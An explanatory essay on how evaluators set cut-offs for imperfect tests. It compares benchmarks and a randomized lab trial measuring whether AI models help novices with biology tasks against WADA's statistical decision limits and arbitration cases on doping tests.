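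Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments. Leading human experts averaged 22% on portions of it and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Some of the gap between the assisted novices and the latest models may reflect differences between the models, but an evaluator who looked only at the assisted novices could have greatly underestimated what a more skilful user would get.

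### What biology benchmarks can establish

A proxy task may not track the dangerous capability, even if the task is reliable and the evaluator elicits the model's full ability on it. If the proxy is easier than the real task or leaves out some of its obstacles, it will produce false positives. If it tests a skill that attackers don't need, a low score may be a false negative.

In June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis of how eight developers tested for biological risk. It found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of the publicly described benchmarks.

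Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much use to someone attempting it. Even correct answers, though, may fail to help a novice who handles the equipment badly or has no laboratory. The benchmarks may therefore have high sensitivity, but nobody knows their specificity.

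A high score on one of the benchmarks could mislead. The model has to find errors that the designers introduced into published laboratory protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could read the correct protocol. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new benchmark in November 2026, says that existing tests may also miss the ambiguity of ordinary results, because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

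The reassuring half of Ho and Berg's argument depends on good elicitation. It also stopped helping developers much once models began to outscore experts, because developers then had only ambiguous results. Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the evaluations couldn't rule the danger out.

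People who doubt that LLMs pose a biological risk often stress tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Ho and Berg suspected that some skeptics overstate its importance, but thought that only experiments in a physical laboratory could settle the question. A 2024 pilot with eight people was too small to settle it, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

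### A randomized trial in the laboratory

The largest such experiment so far is the 153-person trial mentioned in the first section. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's leading models in mid-2025, without their safety filters.

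Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence but used harmless materials. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

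Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. The tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The table gives the results for this outcome and for cell culture, and an estimate the researchers calculated afterwards for a typical task.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
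| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The difference on the main outcome was not statistically significant. The groups differed significantly on cell culture only among regular attenders, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes. But the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. These results suggest that AI helped somewhat, even though it didn't lead more people to complete the core tasks.

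Very few people in either group finished, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The internet group's rate was much lower. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of a significant result if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

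The trial was therefore a detector with low sensitivity. Suppose that before the trial, someone thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. With a 5% false-positive rate, the non-significant result should lower their probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If they had instead thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, their probability of a tripling should fall from 50% to 22%.

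### What the interval can rule out

The pooled estimate of 1.42 combines evidence from all five tasks, so it is more informative than the count of nine people who finished the core tasks. It is also more open to question, because the researchers did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by between 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) and 2.62.

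That is good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect." But the interval includes both a doubling and no effect. A developer could reasonably use the trial as evidence that mid-2025 models were below a capability threshold of a fivefold increase in novices' success, but not that they were below a threshold of a doubling. OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" help and gives no ratio, so people could disagree about whether the interval shows that the models were below it.

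The interval also leaves out errors from differences between the trial and a real attack. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Ho and Berg warned before the trial that such help could make a study overstate uplift. They also noted that a study could understate it, because real attackers may have more time and stronger motivation than paid volunteers.

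Elicitation was probably weak too. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. More effort might not have been enough, since the heavier users did no better at cell culture than the lighter ones. In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's authors explains that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. The result may therefore understate what people could do after months of practice, or with tools that other companies build around the model.

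### Wrong advice and newer models

In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so most failures seemed to happen at the laboratory bench, and a lack of tacit knowledge seemed a possible explanation for the poor results.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of fragments and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The original measure was probably reliable,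 since anyone counting the same requests by the same rule would have reached 56, but it wasn't a valid measure of whether participants knew what to use.

The models often gave bad advice about choosing the fragments, a task that required no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had selected these models partly for their high scores on benchmarks that included DNA assembly. The benchmarks therefore overstated how well the models would help novices, even with work done entirely on a computer. Part of the reason may be that the models gave worse answers to poorly written prompts, a weakness that doesn't show up on test questions written by experts.

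Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Zhang and colleagues' large effect came from computer-based tasks, so it can't substitute for a laboratory trial. The 2.62 upper limit applies to mid-2025 models, and a developer can't assume it holds for a model released in late 2026.

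Trials of this kind take too long to run before every release. A team of four needed more than a year to prepare and run this one, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The METR post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict real uplift. Developers would rely on the benchmarks between trials. The post acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the possible harm in the meantime is tolerable.

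## How anti-doping authorities set their cut-offs

Anti-doping authorities also have to act on tests whose error rates they know only roughly, and they publish the rules they use. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes these rules for most international sport, uses different kinds of cut-off for different substances. For many drugs, any trace counts as a violation. For a few medicines, athletes may have some of the drug in their bodies, up to a limit. For hormones that everyone produces, the cut-off has to separate normal levels from abnormal ones. Each method gives a different weight to false positives and misses.

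### When any amount counts

WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code*, in force from 1 January 2027, treats any quantity of a prohibited substance that a laboratory reports as a violation, unless WADA has set a decision limit for that substance. The anti-doping authority doesn't have to show that the athlete took the substance on purpose, or even carelessly.

Having no lower limit makes sense for a synthetic drug that the human body can't produce. A clean athlete should have none of it, so the cut-off can be as low as the laboratory's equipment allows without flagging anyone for natural variation. But athletes can also absorb traces from contaminated meat, supplements or cosmetics. A positive result from contaminated meat is correct under the Code, because the substance was there, but it is a false positive if it is used as evidence that the athlete was trying to cheat. Without a lower limit, authorities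 will accuse some of these athletes, but they will also catch dopers whose last dose has almost left the body.

For some substances, WADA softens the rule by setting a minimum reporting level and telling laboratories not to report an estimated concentration below it. This spares athletes with very small traces and lets a few more dopers escape. Athletes can't challenge the level. They also can't defend themselves by arguing that the true concentration may have been below it, because the laboratory only has to estimate the amount.

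### Thresholds and guard bands

WADA allows athletes with asthma to inhale limited doses of salbutamol, so it needs a threshold that separates treatment from excessive use. A reading just above the threshold could result from measurement error, so laboratories add a safety margin, called a guard band, to the threshold to get the decision limit. WADA's rule for handling measurement uncertainty changed on 1 September 2010, according to its statement on the salbutamol limit (WADA, 2018).

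Suppose a drug has a threshold of 100 units and the laboratory's measurements have a standard deviation of 5 units (both figures are invented). The laboratory needs a guard band of 1.645 × 5, or 8.2 units, to give an athlete exactly at the threshold only a 5% chance of testing positive.

| True concentration | Chance of a reading above 100 | Chance of a reading above 108.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 16% | 0.4% |
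| 100 | 50% | 5% |
| 105 | 84% | 26% |
| 110 | 98% | 64% |

The guard band almost eliminates false positives among athletes slightly under the threshold, but it also makes the laboratory miss most of those slightly over it. It is a good choice if wrongly accusing someone is much worse than missing a marginal case. A minimum reporting level has no guard band, so for an athlete just below one, the risk of a false positive is roughly that shown in the middle column.

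A guard band of this kind covers only measurement error. An athlete whose body clears the drug unusually slowly could take a permitted dose and still test well over the threshold, even if the measurement were perfect.

### A limit from a reference population

Everyone's body produces growth hormone, so finding it in a sample proves nothing. WADA approves two tests for its misuse. One compares different forms of the hormone, and athletes' challenges to it are the subject of the next section. The other, GH-2000, measures two proteins in the blood, IGF-I and P-III-NP, which rise after someone injects growth hormone. Böhning, Böhning and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse*, give the original score for men as

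−6.586 + 2.100 × log(IGF-I) + 2.905 × log(P-III-NP) − 101.737 / age

WADA requires a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. On a normal curve, that puts the limit 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. For one pair of laboratory methods, a reference population of 947 elite male athletes had a mean of 6.5393 and a standard deviation of 1.2412. The basic limit is therefore

6.5393 + 3.72 × 1.2412 = 11.16

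These 947 men are only a sample. If their scores happened to be lower or less varied than those of clean athletes in general, a limit of 11.16 would flag more than 1 clean athlete in 10,000. The limit therefore includes an extra term for sampling error, which Böhning, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Exact statistical calculation of the uncertainty term in the decision limits*, give as

1.65 × s × √[(1 + 3.72² / 2) / n]

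where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of athletes. The 1 inside the brackets comes from uncertainty about the mean. The 3.72² / 2, which is about 6.9, comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation, and it is larger because the limit multiplies any error in the standard deviation by 3.72. The factor of 1.65 gives 95% confidence that the limit is high enough. For 947 athletes the whole term is 0.187, which brings the decision limit to 11.34.

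(Readers who check this against the age-adjustment paper will find a different formula for the sampling term, which gives only about 0.04. The paper's table of results has 0.187, so the mistake seems to be in the printed formula and not in the limit.)

With a reference population of 1,000, this method averages 0.59 false positives per 10,000 clean athletes, or about 1 in 17,000. The extra caution also makes misses more likely. A man whose usual score is average has to raise it by 4.8 points to reach the limit, while a man whose usual score is two standard deviations below average has to raise it by 7.3 points and so can take more growth hormone without testing positive. Böhning and colleagues give no miss rate because they had no scores from confirmed dopers.

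So WADA has followed the Neyman-Pearson rule. In the earlier worked example, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 made sense only if a false positive was about 26 times as bad as a miss. The 95% confidence level doesn't seem to reflect a judgement about how bad each error is either. Böhning and colleagues presume that the researchers who first suggested it chose it because it is the usual level in statistics.

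The limit also depends on the shape of the score distribution. Statistical tests found no significant departure from a normal distribution, but a sample of 947 should contain only about 0.1 scores beyond the 1-in-10,000 point, so the data can't directly confirm that rate. The athletes in the database gave their blood at sporting events, including the 2011 world athletics championships, and if some of them were doping, the limit is probably too high.

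More data did reveal one bias in the original score. It overcorrected for the decline in men's growth hormone with age, so older men scored too high. On average, a clean 35-year-old man scored about 0.3 points more than a 25-year-old. Under the same normal curve, that nearly triples his chance of a false positive, although the overall rate for men could still look acceptable. The age-adjustment paper proposed subtracting 0.032 points for each year above the average age of 25.09, and adding the same amount for each year below it. This raised the decision limit only from 11.34 to 11.35.

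### Tolerance limits

The formula for the sampling term relies on approximations that work well only in large samples. Böhning and colleagues replaced them with an exact calculation. They looked for a multiplier h that satisfies

P(sample mean + h × s ≥ μ + 3.72σ) = 0.95

where μ and σ are the true mean and standard deviation for clean athletes. Nobody knows μ or σ, but the condition rearranges into one about a quantity that follows a known distribution, the non-central t, whatever their values. The multiplier therefore depends only on the number of athletes. The result is a tolerance limit: with 95% confidence, at least 99.99% of clean athletes score below it.

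| Athletes in the reference population | Multiplier, approximate | Multiplier, exact | False positives per 10,000, approximate | False positives per 10,000, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.19 | 6.22 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 3.72 | 3.72 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With about 1,000 athletes, the two methods give nearly the same limit, so WADA didn't need to change its existing limits. The exact method would matter more if a laboratory adopted a new way of measuring the proteins and had tried it on only a few dozen people. The small reference population would then lead to a higher cut-off, which would make doping harder to detect. The exact method still assumes a normal curve, so it doesn't remove the doubt about the tail.

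*Combined statistical decision limits based on two GH-2000 scores*, by Liu, Bretz and colleagues, shows how to lower the cut-offs without exceeding the target false-positive rate. WADA requires laboratories to measure each protein by two methods, which gives two scores, and a result is positive only if both are above their limits. If each limit allows 1 false positive in 10,000, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a clean athlete must exceed both limits to test positive. Liu and colleagues used data from 917 women to calculate how far both limits could fall before the combined rate reached the target. One fell from 9.34 to 8.99 and the other from 8.57 to 8.20. The lower limits catch more dopers at the same guaranteed false-positive rate. The gain is smaller the more closely the two scores agree among clean athletes, and there would be none if they agreed perfectly.

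### The biological passport

A limit set from a reference population does not account for differences in people's natural levels. The athlete biological passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, tracks an athlete's blood markers over time. The expected range for each marker comes from the general population at first, then depends increasingly on the athlete's own history as results accumulate. A value outside the range is a statistical flag that prompts experts to review the whole profile. The authority may then test the athlete more often or use the profile itself as proof of doping.

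If the expected range covers 99.7% of a clean athlete's results, about 3% of clean athletes will have at least one result outside it over ten independent measurements of one marker. That rate would be far too high if every flag led to a ban, but it is tolerable if a flag leads only to an expert review or another blood sample. The passport therefore uses a sensitive cut-off for review and a much stricter, though less precisely defined, standard for punishment. Similarly, a doctor can order another test before deciding on treatment.

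### A placebo-controlled study

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and some endurance athletes inject it so that their blood carries more oxygen. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of how well EPO tests work. The trial randomly assigned 48 trained male cyclists to weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. The EPO doses averaged 6,000 units, similar to known practice in professional cycling. A WADA-accredited laboratory in Ghent tested seven urine samples from each cyclist without knowing who had received EPO. It used sarcosyl-PAGE, which separates EPO molecules by their apparent mass, and isoelectric focusing, which separates them by their electrical properties.

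| Time since last dose | Users caught by sarcosyl-PAGE | Users caught by isoelectric focusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours (7 days since the dose before) | 50% | 42% |
| 2 days | 81% | 86% |
| 3 to 5 days | 95–100% | 50–68% |
| 6 days | 95–100% | 25% |
| 7 days | 50% | 22% |
| 11 days | 29% | 21% |
| 12 days | 18% | 0% |
| 13 and 16 days | 0% | 0% |

Sarcosyl-PAGE had an overall sensitivity of 64%, but this depends on when the researchers took samples. The test catches nearly everyone within a few days of a dose but nobody two weeks later, even though the athlete may still benefit because red blood cells live for about 120 days. Exercise may also affect the result. Four cyclists tested positive on the day of a race up Mont Ventoux, 11 or 12 days after their last dose, but tested negative about eight hours later, after they had finished the race.

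In the first round of testing, sarcosyl-PAGE flagged seven samples from cyclists on the placebo, a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Isoelectric focusing flagged nine, or 6.0%. WADA's procedure requires a second analysis of suspicious samples, so Heuberger and colleagues relabelled the seven samples that sarcosyl-PAGE had flagged, mixed them with seven others and sent them back. This time the laboratory classified all 14 correctly. They couldn't explain why the first results differed, and thought the test might vary from one run to the next.

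Seven samples are too few to show that the second analysis is reliable. It could wrongly confirm as many as 35% of false alarms and still have a 5% chance of getting all seven right. Routine testing provides better evidence. From 2012 to 2017, laboratories tested 200,451 urine samples for EPO and similar drugs and reported 305 positives. If they wrongly flagged 4.3% of samples at first, as in the study, there would have been about 8,600 false alarms. Even if all 305 reported positives were wrong, later checks would have removed about 96% of those false alarms.

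The researchers also assessed the passport, using an approximation with 99.7% ranges because they didn't have WADA's software. Two experts judged each cyclist's profile separately. Both identified 21 of the 23 EPO users as positive or suspicious, a sensitivity of 91%. One expert flagged none of the 24 cyclists on the placebo, and the other called one of them suspicious. With only 24 clean cyclists, though, the first expert's false-positive rate could still be as high as 12%. Heuberger and colleagues add that the passport may catch a smaller share of real dopers, who can take smaller doses and may be tested at times when doping is harder to detect.

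### Tests with no numerical limit

A sarcosyl-PAGE test produces an image, and someone has to judge whether a faint smear lies above the band that natural EPO leaves, with no numerical cut-off between positive and negative. In *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (*EMBO Reports*, 2022), Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and Boye argue that most doping tests lack a defined decision limit. The outcome can then depend on who reads the result and how sensitive the laboratory's equipment is.

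The Polish canoeist Adam Seroczynski tested positive at the 2008 Olympics for clenbuterol, a drug that some farmers have given to livestock. The concentration was below 0.4 nanograms per millilitre, and he blamed contaminated meat. WADA required laboratories to be able to detect only 2 nanograms, so a different laboratory could have missed the trace without breaking any rule. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) argued that any amount was a violation, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld its decision. Journalists later discovered that other athletes' samples from the same Games had also contained clenbuterol. The IOC said it had not pursued those athletes because their levels were below 1 nanogram and the drug probably came from meat. A published reporting level of 1 nanogram would have cleared Seroczynski as well.

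Researchers can sometimes assess a test's sensitivity and specificity without a decision limit, although Nissen-Meyer and colleagues claim otherwise. Heuberger and colleagues did so for a test read by eye, by sending a laboratory samples from known users and non-users. But their figures come from one laboratory, which counted doubtful samples as negative. A laboratory that counted faint smears as positive would catch more dopers and accuse more clean athletes.

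The critics also dispute the case of Steven Colvert, an Irish sprinter whom arbitrators found guilty of using EPO. Representatives of two WADA laboratories had said that only an expert could clearly identify such a low dose. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2016) published a reply to earlier criticism of the case. The reply stated that more than 40 research articles supported the methods, that WADA's criteria were public, and that the Cologne laboratory had tested Colvert's samples five times with two techniques and obtained consistent results. It also objected that the critics had offered no data of their own.

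The five tests are good evidence against a random error but weaker evidence against a systematic one, because anything else in the urine that could cause a smear might do so every time. The placebo study gives the laboratory some support, because the seven false alarms disappeared on retesting and the two techniques never wrongly flagged the same sample. But it had no example of a clean sample with a faint smear that persisted, so it can't show how often that happens.

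Nissen-Meyer and colleagues want a clear decision limit for every drug, and accept that a few dopers would escape as a result. For a test like sarcosyl-PAGE, which produces an image, someone would first have to turn that image into a number. Until then, blind tests on known samples could at least measure how strict each laboratory's readers are.

### From a positive result to a ban

Laboratories keep part of each sample as a "B sample". The authority can normally prove that a substance was present only if the B sample confirms the first result or the athlete waives the second analysis. This protects well against mix-ups. If a laboratory made unrelated mistakes in 1% of analyses, it would get both analyses wrong once in 10,000 cases. A second analysis doesn't help an athlete with a naturally high GH-2000 score, because both samples contain the same blood.

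The authority must then prove the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of a hearing panel. WADA defines this standard as more than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and gives no percentage. If a panel took it to mean a probability of 80%, the cost rule would imply that a wrongful finding was four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a positive result may not meet this standard. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the athletes tested are using growth hormone and that the test catches 10% of them. Among a million athletes, it would catch 100 dopers and wrongly flag about 100 clean athletes, so about half of the positive results would come from clean athletes. The panel may have other evidence, but the Code doesn't require it to start with an estimate of how common doping is. Under the Code, decision limits are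 presumed to be scientifically valid if WADA approved them after consulting scientists or if they have been peer reviewed. An athlete who wants to rebut that presumption must first notify WADA.

The length of the ban depends on the substance and on what each side can prove. "Specified" substances are those that athletes are more likely to have taken for reasons other than improving performance.

| Finding | Ban under the 2027 Code |
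|---|---|
| Non-specified substance, with no mitigating proof | 4 years |
| Non-specified substance, and the athlete proves its source and a lack of intent | 2 years, or less if fault was low |
| Specified substance | 2 years, or 4 if the authority proves intent |
| Contaminated source, and the athlete proves no significant fault | Between a reprimand and 2 years |
| The athlete proves no fault at all | None |

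The rule on contaminated sources covers substances athletes were exposed to, as well as those they swallowed or used. Athletes have to establish the source on a balance of probability and separately show that they were not significantly at fault. They may avoid a ban entirely if no reasonable person would have expected any risk.

### Lighter sanctions and lower cut-offs

A lighter sanction makes a false positive less harmful, so it can justify a lower cut-off. In the earlier worked example, one case in ten is a true positive and a wrongful full ban is 100 times as bad as a miss. Suppose some innocent athletes can prove what happened and get only a reprimand, which is as bad as a miss, while all dopers who test positive still get the full ban.

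| Innocent athletes who get only a reprimand | Average harm of a false positive | Best cut-off | Dopers caught | Clean athletes flagged, per 100,000 | Clean athletes fully banned, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4.40 | 0.8% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 50.5 | 4.06 | 2% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Nine in ten | 10.9 | 3.29 | 10% | 50 | 5 |

If nine in ten innocent athletes can clear themselves, a lower cut-off minimises total harm, and the test can catch 12 times as many dopers. But it also flags nearly 100 times as many clean athletes, and the number of clean athletes who serve a full ban rises about ninefold. The lower cut-off is therefore worse for innocent athletes who can't prove where the substance came from.

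Nine in ten is probably optimistic, since tracing a contaminated meal is difficult. Jarrion Lawson, an American track and field athlete who tested positive for the steroid trenbolone, said he learned of the result two months after giving his sample, too late to investigate easily. The Court of Arbitration for Sport eventually accepted that contaminated meat was the likelier explanation and annulled his suspension. By then, according to Nissen-Meyer and colleagues, he had been out of competition for 18 months and had paid considerable legal fees. Athletes suffer such harm while they wait for a decision, even when the final sanction is lighter.

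The Code also reduces a ban by 25%, for example from four years to three, if the athlete admits the violation and accepts the penalty within 20 days of the charge. An innocent athlete who can't explain the result, and who thinks the chance of losing is above 75%, would expect to serve less time by confessing. So researchers who use sanctioned athletes to measure a test's sensitivity can't assume that all of them doped, even those who confessed.

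## The growth hormone cases, where the cut-off itself was disputed

Between 2011 and 2014, two skiers and a cyclist contested positive results from WADA's other growth hormone test, the isoform test. All three had readings above the published limits. The Court of Arbitration for Sport acquitted the first athlete and banned the other two. The outcomes depended on how far the readings were above the limits and how well WADA could explain where the limits came from.

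### The isoform test and its 2010 limits

The pituitary gland releases growth hormone in about ten pulses a day, and the amount in the blood can vary 500-fold between a pulse and a quiet period, so a limit on the total amount would be useless. The test instead measures the ratio between different forms of the hormone, called isoforms. The natural hormone is a mixture of several isoforms, while the manufactured drug contains only one. An injection raises the level of that isoform and makes the body release less of the others, which changes the ratio. German Sport University Cologne's *Detection of HGH Doping* reports that exercise raises all the isoforms together, so the ratio stays roughly constant.

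Laboratories measure the ratio with two kits, which use different antibodies and so need different limits. In 2010, WADA set the limits for men at 1.81 for kit 1 and 1.68 for kit 2. An athlete tests positive only if the A sample exceeds both limits and, if the laboratory analyses the B sample, that sample does too.

WADA had not published its calculations, but many of the details emerged in the first of the three cases, the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013). WADA had started with samples from 300 athletes, taken at the 2009 world athletics championships and by Germany's anti-doping agency. It kept those with enough hormone to measure, fitted a curve to the men's ratios, and took the 99.99th percentile, which only 1 clean man in 10,000 should exceed. African men tended to have higher ratios than Caucasian men, so WADA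 analysed the two groups separately and, to be cautious, used the higher limits for everyone. Those limits came from 45 African men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

### Veerpalu: a reliable test with unproven limits

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier with two Olympic gold medals, gave blood in January 2011. His kit 1 ratios were 2.62 in the A sample and 2.73 in the B sample, and his kit 2 ratios were 3.07 and 2.00. The International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years.

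In March 2013, the Court overturned the ban. The panel of arbitrators found the test itself reliable, but FIS also had to prove that the limits were sound. For three reasons, the panel wasn't satisfied that the limits gave the claimed specificity of 99.99%.

The first was the small number of men. Even if WADA's curve had exactly the right shape, there was about a 5% chance that a limit calculated from 45 men would flag more than 1 clean man in 800. The formula used to allow for sampling error in the GH-2000 limits would have raised such a limit from 3.72 to about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Fischer and Berry, in *Statisticians Introduce Science to International Doping Agency*, report that WADA made no such allowance.

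WADA had checked the limits in two later studies, but it still had little evidence for kit 2. When WADA published the limits, it had usable kit 2 results from only 142 men. The second study, finished after Veerpalu's test, had them from 352.

The panel also couldn't tell which samples WADA had left out of its studies, or whether the exclusions were justified. FIS said that WADA had removed seven samples from the second study because they were suspicious, came from known users or had reached the laboratory in poor condition. It is reasonable to remove an athlete who has admitted doping, but removing a result because it is high is circular, since the study is meant to find out how high clean athletes' results can be.

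Suppose the kit 2 limit was much too low and flagged 1 clean man in 100. Among 350 clean men, three or four would exceed it. If WADA removed them as suspicious, nobody left in the study would exceed the limit, and the study would seem to confirm the limit. A curve fitted to the remaining men would also have too short a tail. At the hearing, Berry asked WADA's statistician whether he had first "cut off the tail of the distribution" and then claimed the tail was small.

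This objection applies to the later studies. According to FIS, WADA had not removed any high values from the 2009 data that produced the limits. Keeping high values has the opposite risk, because those from undetected dopers could push the limit too high. The panel recommended that future studies record each exclusion and the reason for it.

The third reason was that WADA changed its account of the curve. Its experts told the panel that they had used a lognormal curve, and one said that this curve also fitted the larger set of later samples. Six months after the hearing, FIS disclosed that WADA had switched to a gamma curve for the later studies because the lognormal curve fitted their data badly. Fischer and Berry say that FIS disclosed this only after Veerpalu's experts had obtained the data and shown the poor fit.

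The choice of curve can matter a lot, even when both curves seem to fit most athletes. The table compares two invented curves for clean men, each with a mean ratio of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Share of clean men below the ratio | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 99.99% | 1.64 | 1.90 |

Data from a few hundred men can show where the 95% point is, but the gamma and lognormal curves give almost the same value there. If the lognormal curve is correct and the laboratory uses the gamma limit of 1.64, it will flag about 1 clean man in 1,800 instead of 1 in 10,000.

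WADA had chosen the lognormal curve for the 2009 data because it gave higher limits, which favoured athletes. In the later studies, the gamma curve gave limits below the published ones, and WADA took this as confirmation of the published limits. The panel accepted that the lognormal curve fitted the later data badly, but it rejected WADA's conclusion because it believed a lognormal curve would have given limits well above the published ones.

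The panel said that better studies might confirm, raise or lower the limits, and that many factors suggested Veerpalu had used growth hormone. But all four readings had to be positive, and his second kit 2 reading, 2.00, was so close to the disputed limit that the panel couldn't exclude a negative result. The panel had no evidence that his ratios were natural, but it acquitted him because FIS couldn't justify the cut-off.

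### The critics and the test's developers

Krista Fischer, a biostatistician at the University of Tartu, presented the statistical arguments for Veerpalu's side, and Donald Berry, a biostatistician at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, advised his lawyers, so neither was neutral. But the panel accepted several of their criticisms, and some, such as the weakness of an estimate based on 45 men, are easy to check.

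Their article goes further than the panel did, arguing that authorities shouldn't use a doping test until researchers have tried it on known users and non-users, without telling the people who collect the samples who the users are, and with the analysis planned in advance. It also suggests that Veerpalu's age, low air pressure or a hard training session of more than three hours might have affected his ratio, although the panel had rejected his arguments about individual circumstances.

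Martin Bidlingmaier, who led the development of the test, thought the results were clear. He and his colleagues had described the method in *High-Sensitivity Chemiluminescence Immunoassays for Detection of Growth Hormone Doping in Sports* (2009). In an interview that Fischer and Berry quote, he said that the Court had accepted the test and the laboratory work, and that the dispute was only about the statistics used to separate positives from negatives. He said that, as a physician and biochemist, he had no idea whether the criticism of the statistics was valid.

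He and a co-developer, Christian Strasburger, later testified in the second case that they knew of no evidence that exercise, stress, altitude, age or ethnicity affected the ratio. They said such factors could change the total amount of hormone but not its composition. Their testimony answers the suggestion that training or altitude had caused a false positive, but not the criticism of the limits. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2009 study, which found higher ratios in African men, although WADA found no consistent ethnic differences when it analysed more data.

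### Sinkewitz: the argument from distance

After the Veerpalu decision, FasterSkier reported that the Court had effectively made it impossible to prosecute anyone else using the same limits. Eleven months later, the Court banned the German cyclist Patrick Sinkewitz, who had tested positive under those limits in February 2011. A German tribunal had earlier acquitted him because WADA had not documented its calculations well enough.

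In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2012/A/2857 Nationale Anti-Doping Agentur Deutschland v. Patrick Sinkewitz* (2014), the panel treated the limits as advice to laboratories about which results to report. The offence was having the drug in the athlete's body, and the authority could prove that by any reliable means. The panel therefore asked the experts whether Sinkewitz's ratios showed doping regardless of the limits.

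Six experts called by Germany's anti-doping agency, including Bidlingmaier, said they clearly did. Sinkewitz's experts replied that there weren't enough data to exclude a false positive, and one thought doping no more than "likely". The panel sided with the agency's experts. It reasoned that flaws in the data or statistics would help Sinkewitz only if they meant the correct limits were above his ratios, which he had not shown. He received an eight-year ban because it was his second offence.

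The table compares his results with Veerpalu's and with those of Juha Lallukka, the Finnish skier in the third case.

| | Kit 1, A and B samples | Kit 2, A and B samples | Lowest kit 2 reading, compared with the 2010 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 limit for men | 1.81 | 1.68 | |
| Veerpalu | 2.62, 2.73 | 3.07, 2.00 | 19% above |
| Sinkewitz | 2.45, 3.16 | 2.43, 2.34 | 39% above |
| Lallukka | 3.74, 3.44 | 2.82, 2.65 | 58% above |

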